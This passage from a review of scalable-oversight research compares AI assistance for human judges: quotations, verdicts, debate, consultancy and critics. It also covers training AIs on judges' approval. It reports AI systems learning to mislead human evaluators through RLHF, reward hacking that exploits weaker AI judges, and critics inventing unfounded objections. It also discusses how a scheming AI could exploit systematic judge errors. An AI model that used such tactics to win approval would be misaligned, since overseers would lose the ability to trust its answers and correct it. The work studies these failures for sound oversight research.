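| AI's verdict alone | 60.5% | 100% | 0% |

Search results with quotations were the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, possibly because the AI sometimes found good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Search results alone made no difference, so the selection of quotations seems to have been the useful part.

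Adding reasoning and verdicts helped people more when the AI was right but caused significant over-reliance when it was wrong. Adding confidence as well gave a similar result, with 84 percent accuracy when the AI was right. Participants over-relied on the assistant even though they had read that it made mistakes and that they should be critical of it, and the display repeated the warning.

The success of quotations depended on the router. If people responded in the same way to an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, they would score about 78 percent with quotations and 82 percent with the fuller display. They would do better to accept every verdict, which would score 90 percent.

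The advantage of quotations is not certain. Even if none of the nine displays had any effect, there could be up to a one in five chance that at least one would appear to make this much difference compared with unaided judging. Jain and colleagues also ran a version in which participants could double their pay by being at least 80 percent accurate. In that version, participants with quotations scored 72.4 percent and unaided participants 68.9 percent, a difference that was no longer significant.

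The bonus did not fix over-reliance on the display that showed reasoning and verdicts either, although payment had reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments. Fact-checkers who try harder may still find only inconclusive web pages.

### Judges improve with practice

Jain and colleagues ran another round with the quotation display to get several ratings per sentence for a majority vote. The majority vote was right on 84.5 percent of the 280 sentences. Routing now gave an overall accuracy of 91.3 percent, two points higher than routing with unaided judges and 3.6 points higher than the AI alone.

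But the unaided ratings behind the 89.3 percent came from the first wave, when participants were new to the task. The 91.3 percent came from a later round that was open to everyone who had taken part before. Practice could explain some or all of the two-point gain. Jain and colleagues mention this possibility and ran a final wave that allows a fairer comparison.

In that wave, unaided participants scored 82.7 percent on all the sentences, up from 75.1 percent in the first. On the 280 uncertain sentences they scored 74.1 percent, up from 67.3 percent in the second wave. This gain of 6.8 points without assistance was slightly larger than the 6 points that quotations had added. The better participants may also have been more likely to come back, so practice might not be the whole explanation.

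| Who judged the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| Unaided people, first wave | 89.3% |
| People with quotations, later round | 91.3% |
| Unaided people, final wave | 90.3% |
| People with quotations, final wave | 90.5% |
| People with quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, final wave | 88.9% |

The difference between 90.3 and 90.5 percent is about four sentences. The final wave had fewer ratings per sentence than the earlier ones, so its figures can be compared with each other but not directly with the 91.3 percent. These figures show no sign that quotations helped experienced judges. Perhaps these judges had become good enough at searching to find similar evidence themselves.

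The fullest display, which showed reasoning, verdicts and confidence, had become harmful, lowering individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 percent. As judges improve, they give more right answers that a wrong AI verdict can overturn and fewer wrong answers that a right one can correct.

The gain from routing itself is better supported. Jain and colleagues chose the 62 percent threshold because it worked well on the first wave's ratings, which would tend to inflate the 89.3 percent figure. But routing with the same threshold also beat the AI alone on the new ratings collected in the final wave. The threshold has not yet been tested on new sentences.

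### Checking against a court file

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* reports better results with a display that did include verdicts. A court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond, but it must first check that the claim meets legal requirements. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests for default judgments a year in debt collection cases, and its staff have about four minutes for each. The researchers audited 188 cases that the court had approved and found that 4 percent had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

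Their assistant, built on GPT-4.1, examined seven requirements. For each one, it found the relevant pages, copied out quotations, and confirmed that they appeared in the file before writing a verdict and an explanation. In one example, the assistant had to determine whether the complaint stated the date of the last payment. It answered yes, quoted the sentence giving the date as December 4, 2022, and linked to the page with the quotation highlighted.

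Sixty-six law students each reviewed 12 cases after 80 minutes of training, half with the assistant and half without it. Averaged over the seven requirements, students scored 88.4 percent without the assistant and 93.7 percent with it, while the assistant alone scored 92.7 percent. The aided students were also 26 percent faster. They did better than both the unaided students and the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but their lead over the assistant was only one to three points, and the researchers did not show that this lead was more than chance.

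These percentages can mislead because defects were rare. In the 204 reviews by each group, only 89 of the 1,428 requirements were unmet. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would have missed every defect and still scored 93.8 percent, about the same as the aided students. The paper's other figures allow a rough count of the two kinds of mistake.

| | Unaided students | Students with the assistant |
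|---|---|---|
| Defects caught, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Valid requirements wrongly rejected, out of 1,339 | about 144 | about 76 |

The assistant seems to have helped on both counts, mostly by preventing false alarms. Students who had its help caught most of its mistakes, though they sometimes relied on it too much.

Checking was easier in this task than in the fact-checking experiment because all the evidence was in one file of about 55 pages, so students didn't have to search the web or decide which sites to trust. Most questions were also about what the documents said, so a genuine quotation could often settle them. The assistant saved the most time on requirements that involved looking through many pages for a particular fact. It saved less on tracing who had owned the debt, which took more reasoning after the student had found the documents.

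A quotation is less useful when the assistant says that something is missing. If it reports that no document supports the debtor's address, there is no sentence to highlight, and the reviewer has to search the file to be sure. A reviewer who trusts the report without searching may reject a valid claim. Fok and Weld describe the same one-way checking for mazes.

The students had more time than court staff, and they worked from a checklist that the court does not normally use. They were also new to this kind of review, just as the first participants in the fact-checking study were new to fact-checking. Court staff may have handled hundreds of cases, so they might gain less from the quotations or be more easily led away from answers they would have got right. The researchers plan to test the assistant with the court for a year, which should show whether reviewers keep checking the quotations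 once the work becomes routine.

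## Opposing arguments and written critiques

The court assistant gave one verdict on each requirement, and law students who doubted it had to think of the objections themselves. A second AI could supply those objections, either by arguing for the opposite answer or by listing flaws in the assistant's answer.

### What a second argument adds

A judge learns little from a single argument if an AI can defend wrong answers as convincingly as right ones, but comparing two arguments can still help. How convincing an argument sounds depends partly on its subject. A page of confident Lojban grammar may impress someone who knows no Lojban, whichever sentence it supports, and a judge who reads only GPT-4's case for sentence A can't tell how much of its appeal comes from this. If the judge also reads a case for sentence B, the subject is the same for both, so any difference in how convincing they are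 is more likely to reflect which sentence is right.

An opponent can also bring up what the first argument left out. GPT-4's argument translates *krixa* as "scream". If a dictionary gives a different meaning, an AI arguing for B can quote it. If that AI never disputes the translation, the judge can be more confident in it. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, expected it to favour the truth as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge must also be able to follow the refutation, and a second technical argument about Lojban may not help any more than the first.

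### Starting from even odds

Giving two answers equal space suggests that they are equally likely. But if an AI that is right 75 percent of the time chose one of them, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of that answer.

Suppose that half of all debates are clear, and that the side the judge finds more convincing is right 90 percent of the time in clear debates but only 60 percent of the time in unclear ones. Suppose also that a debate is equally likely to be clear whether the AI's choice was right or wrong.

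| Accuracy | Clear debates | Unclear debates | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from even odds and follow the better argument | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Accept the AI's choice | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Start from 3 to 1 and update on the debate | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |

A judge who starts from even odds does no better than one who always defers to the AI, while a judge who starts from 3 to 1 in favour of the AI's choice gains 7.5 percentage points by knowing when to ignore the debate. When the debate favours the other answer, the odds rule still leaves the odds at 2 to 1 for the AI's choice if the debate is unclear, but moves them to 3 to 1 against it if the debate is clear.

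Telling judges which answer the AI chose may bring back the bias that debate was supposed to remove. One way to avoid this is to hide the AI's choice, ask the judge for a probability, and combine it with the AI's record using the odds rule. This requires well-calibrated judges who can't guess which side the AI is on.

### Debates about unread stories

Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran early debate experiments in 2022, using the same QuALITY stories that Anthropic's participants had too little time to read. People were both the debaters and the judges. Neither one-round nor two-round debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

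*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used longer debates between more skilled debaters. Most of its 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read the story, but the judge had not. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and both could quote short passages that the software confirmed as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. In the consultancy version, the judge talked to one person, who defended the right answer half the time.

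Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Consultancy began only partway through the project, after some of the debaters had changed, so the comparison is not fully controlled.

The size of the advantage depends on how often the consultant is wrong. Judges were right about 60 percent of the time with a dishonest consultant and about 88 percent of the time with an honest one. The table gives estimates for consultants who are right more often, assuming that judges would respond to them in the same way. The figure for debate stays the same because each answer always has a defender.

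| Consultant's accuracy (score for deference) | Judge's accuracy after consultancy | Judge's accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 84% |
| 75% | 81% | 84% |
| 90% | 85% | 84% |

When the consultant is right 90 percent of the time, debate loses its advantage over consultancy, and accepting every answer the consultant gives works better than either debate or consultancy. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they chose to make the consultant right half the time and that a real AI may be right more often.

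They also ran both versions with GPT-4 in place of the human experts. Judges were right 78 percent of the time after debate and 80 percent after consultancy, no clear difference. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used and rarely engaged with its opponent's points. As a consultant, it was also bad at misleading judges, who were right 87 percent of the time when it defended a wrong answer but only 74 percent when it defended a right one.

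Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters on the same stories and found that debate did beat consultancy. Recchia and colleagues note that, in this line of work, judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate.

In all of these experiments, the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, so they helped partly by finding the relevant passages. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate has less of an advantage when the judge can see the passage too. A judge with web access, like those in the Lojban experiment, is somewhere between these two cases.

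### When the AI picks its side

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of questions, including mathematics, logic and images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were either the same model or weaker ones. When the researchers assigned the sides, judges did better after debate than after consultancy on every type of task. But on questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, judges did little or no better after debate than when they answered without help.

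The researchers then compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the model would have chosen and the other opposes it. Deferring to the model's choice would give the right answer on 88 percent of the questions about a hidden text, 84 percent of the other text questions and 71 percent of the questions with images.

In open consultancy, the model convinced judges of its wrong choices about as easily as its right ones. In open debate, judges were much better at rejecting the wrong choices but slightly worse at accepting the right ones. Because the model was right on 88 percent of the questions about a hidden text, it took a gain of more than seven points of accuracy on the wrong choices to offset each point lost on the right ones.

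On the hidden-text questions, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy than with debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with consultancy. Debate may still be preferable where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

For this comparison, Kenton and colleagues reused the sessions with assigned sides, keeping only those where the assignment matched the model's own choice. The judges therefore could not know which debater was defending that choice, and they started from even odds. Judges who knew the model's choice and how often it was right might have overturned fewer right answers, but they might also have corrected fewer wrong ones.

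### People who start out wrong

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested whether debate can correct people's existing beliefs by having them judge claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after a debate between AIs and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after consultancy. The drop after consultancy was largest among people who held mainstream views, from 63.4 to 55.9 percent.

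In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five versions of an experiment on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read or took part in an exchange with Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. In the debates, two copies of the model argued for three turns of up to 100 words each.

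Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate. After consultancy it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be chance. The percentages imply that the debate group had 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 were right after it. Because this group started below 50 percent, it would have improved even if the debate had made everyone guess at random. With only 92 people, its final score is also not clearly better than guessing.

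Two other groups in the experiment also read a debate, then discussed the question with other people or with AI models. Pooling all three groups gives stronger evidence that reading a debate helps. Accuracy rose from about 48 to 59 percent among about 320 people, which is very unlikely to be luck. Discussion afterwards added little, but combining people's answers in a vote weighted by their confidence gave 65 percent accuracy.

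The researchers had assigned the sides, so always agreeing with the consultant would have scored only 50 percent. Deferring to an ordinary AI, which isn't assigned a side, might have scored higher. Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges of the same statements, and recorded their answers before any debate. When not told to adopt a particular belief, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o were right about 85 percent of the time, and two Gemini models over 90 percent. Someone who asked one of these models and accepted its answer would have done far better than the people who read a debate between two copies of a stronger model.

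Debate had mixed effects on the AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, which could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72 to 48 percent. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and the larger models probably knew most of these facts already.

None of these experiments compares debate between current models with open consultancy for human judges. Two experiments described earlier come closer, because the AI had chosen its own answer. In one, reading arguments for both answers did not significantly improve the overall accuracy of people who questioned GPT-3.5. In the other, Jain and colleagues showed fact-checkers a pair of opposing reports, which did not significantly improve their overall accuracy either. The case for debate as an aid to human judges therefore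 still rests on experiments in which judges who deferred to the AI would have done no better than guessing.

### A critic that may agree

When an AI must always argue against the first answer, its disagreement gives the judge no information, and only the content of its argument can help. A critic that is free to agree also gives the judge a second opinion. If the critic is 80 percent reliable and its errors are unrelated to the first AI's, its disagreement is as strong a piece of evidence as that of the 80 percent reliable judge described earlier. That judge's disagreement was enough to override an AI that is right 75 percent of the time.

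Elasky and colleagues tested a critic of this kind with AI judges on programming problems and visual puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and the critic, another copy of that model, could agree or disagree. Compared with open consultancy, which had no critic, adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims. In one pair where the critic didn't help, researchers reviewed correct verdicts that the judge had reached with and without it. The judge had checked the solution in 67 to 82 percent of those reached without the critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent of those reached with it, where it tended to summarise the critique instead. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message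 rather than later rounds of argument, so a single critique may be able to replace a debate and require less computation.

These results don't show that the judges did better than they would have by deferring. Elasky and colleagues scored them with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones, however many there are of each. If 70 percent of solutions are right, a judge who accepts them all is 70 percent accurate but has a macro-F1 of about 41 percent. A judge can therefore improve a lot on macro-F1 and still be less accurate than someone who accepts everything.

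### Missed errors and invented ones

A critic that lists flaws can miss a real flaw or report one that doesn't exist. Longer lists usually miss fewer real flaws but include more invented ones. The table compares two imaginary critics of an AI that gets 900 of 1,000 two-option questions right. The cautious critic objects to 40 percent of wrong answers and 2 percent of right ones, while the thorough critic objects to 80 percent of wrong answers and 20 percent of right ones.

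| | Cautious critic | Thorough critic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers it objects to | 40 | 80 |
| Right answers it objects to | 18 | 180 |
| Score if the judge rejects every answer it objects to | 922 | 800 |
| Score if the judge checks every objection perfectly | 940 | 980 |

The thorough critic is better for a judge who has the ability and time to check all 260 of its objections, but much worse than no critic for a judge who simply believes them, since deference scores 900. The Lojban judge would be closer to the second kind.

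Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to criticise summaries. One summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the model generated the correct critique that the kingdom was in a video game. A reader who has the story can check this in seconds. People who had the model's critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people without them. They also found 50 percent more of the flaws that other people had planted in deliberately misleading summaries.

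People can find more flaws without getting better at telling good answers from bad ones. In one study, researchers made their AI critic criticize every summary, even perfect ones. They suggested using a separate score to decide whether to ask for a criticism, and another to judge its quality.

At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded them. The researchers then trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, on contractors' ratings of its critiques. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only in a folder called "/safedir", so it checked whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT noted that an attacker could get around the check with a folder whose name began the same way.

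CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors who typically spent about 50 minutes on each review, but it also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors who edited its critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary problems, mostly because they deleted some of its comments. They still reported more imaginary problems than contractors without AI. OpenAI reports that reviewers preferred critiques from people with CriticGPT to those from people without it more than 60 percent of the time.

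McAleese and colleagues could also adjust how thorough CriticGPT was. They had it write many critiques of the same code, scored each one for quality, added a bonus for every problem it listed, and kept the one with the highest total. A larger bonus led to longer critiques that caught more bugs but also invented more. The researchers did not know what size of bonus would be best for training an AI on the contractors' judgments.

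These experiments can't show whether a critic helps people judge answers that are usually right, because all of the code in the main tests contained a known bug, so a reviewer who rejected everything would never have been wrong. Another test looked at ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed 24 percent of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a substantially lower rating to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. This comparison may make the critic look better than it is, because the 24 percent covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, and contractors may have believed some of the problems it invented.

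### Why false alarms cost trust

As the work under review gets better, a larger share of a critic's objections will be false. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) calculates this share for AI reviewers that approve or reject short pieces of code. If 30 percent of the code is defective, 12.1 percent of the rejections will be of correct code. If 10 percent is defective, 34.7 percent will be. With a different set of labels for which code is correct, the 34.7 percent becomes 59.2 percent, and people would do better to ignore all the rejections than to obey them all. Under the first set of labels, the reviewers' error rates imply that about 85 percent of rejections would be false if only 1 percent of the code were defective.

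The reviewers in that calculation had to explain the fault and propose a fix. Asking only for a verdict led to fewer false alarms, but it leaves a programmer with no explanation or fix to check. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) similarly found that models often reject correct code, and that changing the instructions can reduce false rejections but increase false approvals.

A better critic can miss fewer flaws and also report fewer invalid ones. *PRISM* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of research papers. One AI reviewer found 64 percent of the critical flaws, compared with 31 percent for human reviews. About 3.6 percent of the flaws it reported were invalid, compared with about 16.2 percent for another AI reviewer. Both rates of invalid flaws are probably underestimates, because the method for checking the flaws rarely rejected one.

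False alarms also take time to check. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI designed a code reviewer for its own engineers and outside users. They wanted it to report a problem only if the expected benefit is positive:

benefit = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug wastes an hour if nobody catches it, each report takes ten minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another five. A report is then worth making if it has more than about a 23 percent chance of being right. If the bug would waste only ten minutes, the report is never worth making, because checking it would take just as long.

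Trębacz and colleagues let their AI code reviewer miss more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because they expected programmers to bypass a noisy tool. They based this on experience and don't report an experiment that measured the loss of trust. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. Giving the reviewer access to the whole project and letting it run code helped it find more serious problems with fewer false alarms, so making fewer comments wasn't the only way to reduce false alarms.

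Records from public software projects also suggest that wrong comments put programmers off. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,791 comments by AI reviewers. People acted on or marked as resolved about 71 percent of the comments the researchers could classify. In 470 discussions of unresolved comments, the most common explanations were that the suggestion was incorrect or that the AI had mistaken a deliberate design choice for a fault. Long and complicated comments were less likely to get a response. Programmers had replied to only about 7 percent of the unresolved comments, so most of the rest may have been wrong, unimportant or unread.

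An AI reviewer can also mislead by approving of a flaw. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the instruction files that programmers write for AI agents. In one case, a human reviewer noticed that a file referred to a folder that didn't exist, but an AI reviewer listed the file's description of the folders as a strength. Two of the AI reviewers wrote detailed comments but found less than 4 percent of the problems that people had found.

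A critic that flags errors only when it is fairly confident will leave many unflagged. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a review with no complaints as a guarantee. Of the answers that the cautious critic in the table does not flag, 6.4 percent are wrong, compared with 10 percent of answers before the review.

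## AI trained to win the judge's approval

The calculations so far apply to an AI that does not change. GPT-4 had answered all 48 questions before the freelancers saw any of them, so their decisions could not affect its arguments. But developers also use judges' verdicts to train AI systems. After such training, an AI may be more or less accurate than when it was last tested, and it may defend its mistakes better.

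### How a good argument loses its value as evidence

Training makes the AI more likely to give answers that the judge scores highly. Researchers call this score a reward. A wrong answer that convinces the judge gets the same reward as a right one, so the AI can raise its reward either by being right more often or by defending its wrong answers better.

Suppose an AI is right 75 percent of the time, and the judge finds 80 percent of its right answers convincing but only 20 percent of its wrong ones. A right answer is then four times as likely as a wrong one to convince the judge. By the odds rule, this likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds that an answer is right from 3:1 to 12:1 when the judge finds it convincing. The table shows what happens if training improves only the AI's defence of its wrong answers, while the judge keeps approving convincing answers and rejecting the rest.

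| Wrong answers that convince | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a convincing answer is right | Answers approved | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 92% | 65% | 80% |
| 40% | 2 | 86% | 70% | 75% |
| 80% | 1 | 75% | 80% | 65% |

The AI is no more accurate in the last row than in the first. But the judge approves more of its answers, so a developer who looks only at the reward will think the training is working. In the last row, a convincing argument doesn't indicate whether the answer is right, and the judge would do better to accept every answer.

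Elasky and colleagues point out that when the judge approves a wrong answer, the AI learns that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. In the three pairs of models where their critic helped, the judge's approval rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right answers as before.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) measured how training on human approval, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), affects people's judgments. People had a few minutes to check each answer to a question about a long story, or each short computer program. After the training, the models were no better at the tasks but convinced people more often, though nobody had told them to mislead anyone. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage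 points for the stories and 18.3 points for the programs. The models were small by current standards, so these figures show that the problem can occur but not how large it is today.

### Roger's case for trusting the trained AI

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same incentive. In Roger's version of open consultancy, a non-expert judge estimates the probability that the AI's chosen answer is right, and the AI receives that probability as its reward. After training, people accept whichever answer the AI would choose to defend on a new question, so nobody needs to judge the arguments.

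Suppose the best argument for the right answer would make the judge 70 percent confident in it, and the best argument for the wrong answer would make the judge 60 percent confident in that one. The AI gets a higher reward for defending the right answer, even if it is scheming and would prefer to mislead. It can compare the two arguments before choosing, so it would pick the right answer every time. If the answer were instead picked at random and the judge heard only the argument for it, the judge would probably accept it either way and be right half the time.

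The proposal can also work with erratic judges. Even if their reactions vary so much that the right answer wins only 55 percent of debates, the AI's best policy is still to defend the right answer on every question, provided it can't predict the variation.

All of this assumes that the true answer to each question is easier to defend than a false one. If the wrong answer is easier to defend on 20 questions out of 100, and the AI can identify those questions, an AI trained perfectly to win the judge's approval will get those 20 wrong. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, had already proposed measuring the quality of debate designs by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer.

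Judges who provide rewards also have to ignore the AI's track record, unlike judges who are deciding whether to use an answer. If a judge trusts the AI completely and gives every answer the full reward, training can't improve the AI any further. Roger therefore wants the judge to score each argument as if the AI had been defending a randomly chosen answer.

In the discussion below Roger's post, Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 debate experiments with language models, objected that an argument's persuasiveness depends on whether the judge also hears a rival argument. A lay judge might accept a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational, or one that it is irrational, after hearing only that argument, but would have to choose between the two in a debate. Khan saw no reason to think that lay judges who hear only one side find true arguments more convincing than false ones. When they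 find false ones more convincing, a scheming AI would mislead them whenever it could, and they would do better if it had to defend a randomly chosen answer.

Roger agreed that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate for very capable AIs, largely because it often matters how arguments respond to each other. Roger also accepted that the post may have overstated open consultancy's advantage over assigned consultancy, but said people should be able to identify the kinds of question where judges can't tell good arguments from bad, and avoid using the method there. Roger considers it an empirical question when the lack of a rival starts to matter, and for which tasks. Another researcher pointed out that debate can use the same incentive, because an AI trained to win debates will also learn to propose the answer it can best defend.

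Given the set-up, a perfectly trained AI will defend whichever answer earns more reward. Only experiments can show whether that is usually the true answer, whether it remains so as the AI gets better at persuasion, and how much a rival helps. Jones and colleagues estimated that true arguments were only about one percentage point more persuasive than false ones to people with no idea of the answer. This is less damaging to Roger than it looks, because a perfectly trained AI will always be right if truth has a one-point advantage on every question. But the same average could come from a large advantage for truth on about half of the questions and a large disadvantage on the rest, in which case the AI will be right only about half the time.

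### Training against AI judges

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small language model to argue about the QuALITY stories in front of an AI judge that could see only the passages the model quoted. One version learned to win debates, and another learned to persuade the judge with no opponent, defending an answer it had been given.

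Debate training made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate. Consultancy training made the judge side with the consultant more often, 50 percent of the time instead of 36, but did not improve the judge's accuracy. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story, while the consultants seem to have quoted less and repeated themselves more. A different judge ranked the debaters almost exactly as the first judge had, but the two judges agreed much less about the consultants. This suggests that the consultants had partly learned what appealed to the first judge.

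The results support Khan's point about comparison more than the idea that debaters help by refuting each other. The judge was right 68 percent of the time with one consultant, 75 percent with two opposing consultants who had not seen each other's arguments, and 77 percent with debaters.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) came closer to Roger's proposal by letting the AI choose its own answer. The AI solved mathematics problems, and a weaker AI judge that did not change during training decided whether each solution was right. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure accuracy. In the version without a critic, which is close to open consultancy, accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. The AI had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call *reward hacking*. It did this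 partly by sounding authoritative and taking shortcuts in its reasoning.

The other version added a critic, which trained alongside the solver and earned rewards for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent for an AI trained on the answer key. Accuracy with the critic then stayed near its peak. This matters more than the two-point gain because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

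The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early tests it won almost every time by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words, though this also made subtle errors harder to explain. In some versions, they told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely later, because it earned more reward by objecting. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained with debate will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

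One of their tests supports Roger's claim that incentives can override an AI's intentions. They instructed the solver to give wrong answers, but during training it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, whether or not there was a critic. An instruction is probably much easier to override than a hidden aim, and they call this a relatively mild test.

*RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) found that answers can improve even while the judge gets worse. With a weak judge, debate training improved an AI's answers to mathematics questions more than consultancy did, though less than training on the answer key. Meanwhile, the critic learned to make harsh, unfounded criticisms, and the judge rejected more and more right answers. With a judge as capable as the debaters, this happened more slowly, and debate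 had no clear advantage over consultancy. The published results come from a single training run for each method, and the researchers put more work into the debate instructions than the consultancy instructions.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found in early tests that an untrained critic was no better than none. Instead of training, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, generated many answers and kept those that did best with the judge, which takes less compute. They found no clear benefit from improving the critic as well. Extra rounds of debate did make the judge harder to exploit, and Kenton and colleagues found the same when they weakened their judge.

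### Rewarding the truth

A judge who rejects most right answers can still train an AI to be right, because training depends on how much more the judge rewards right answers than wrong ones. The table compares three imaginary judges of an AI that is right 75 percent of the time.

| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Judge's score | Advantage of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0 points |
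| Lenient judge | 80% | 60% | 70% | 20 points |
| Harsh judge | 30% | 5% | 46% | 25 points |

Judges are most accurate when they defer to the AI, but deference gives the AI no incentive to be right. The harsh judge rewards the truth most but would be very bad at deciding which answers to use. Researchers may therefore choose the wrong method for training if they measure only judges' accuracy, or the wrong method for checking answers in use if they measure only the reward for truth.

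Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose to score oversight methods by this advantage. They have an AI argue for the true answer and, separately, for the false one, and compare how strongly the judge believes it each time:

agent score difference = log P(judge believes the true answer) − log P(judge believes the false answer)

If the judge believes the AI with probability 0.8 when it argues for the truth and 0.6 when it lies, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is about 0.29. The difference is zero for a judge who believes everything. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that such a judge would provide no oversight, yet would score higher on accuracy than every method of oversight because current models mostly choose to tell the truth.

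They tried the measure on 100 primary-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their tables use a variant of the measure equal to twice the difference between the two probabilities, so we can convert the results into percentage points.

| Method | Advantage of arguing for the truth |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, AI rewarded for agreeing | 62 points |
| One argument, no questions | 61 points |
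| Consultancy, judge asks questions | 14 to 18 points |
| Debate | 68 to 71 points |

Debate did best, but it added only 6 to 9 points to the judge's unaided score on easy problems. Letting the judge question a lone consultant made the judge's score much worse, apparently because the consultant had more chances to persuade. The AI lied because it was instructed to, so the scores would change if an AI with its own reasons to deceive argued differently. The scores are also averages, and training may lead an AI to the exceptions where lying works. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future tests also look at the worst cases.

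### Mistakes that an AI can learn

Random mistakes by a judge slow training down, but an AI can't learn to cause them. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because an AI may be able to exploit the same weakness on thousands of questions. Kenton and colleagues found that learning to persuade the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did, perhaps because each problem needs its own solution but the judge has the same weaknesses every time.

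According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that judges' systematic mistakes could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries of different kinds of judge may reduce this risk. Carro and colleagues tested such juries with AI judges. When seven judges based on different models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58 to 64 percent. When seven copies of one model did so, accuracy fell from 51 to 48 percent, which could be chance. Going from three copies to seven didn't help either, as one would expect if the copies made the same mistakes. The mixed juries also had varied personas, so using different models may not explain the whole difference. The debaters weren't trained against these juries, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit would last once an AI began to learn a jury's weaknesses.

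*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* instead sketches a form of debate for judges who get a small share of questions wrong, when nobody knows which ones. Even a few such errors may be a problem if debaters can steer the argument towards those questions. Voudouris and colleagues therefore consider it crucial that oversight can withstand the worst claims a debater could lead the judge to, not just typical ones.

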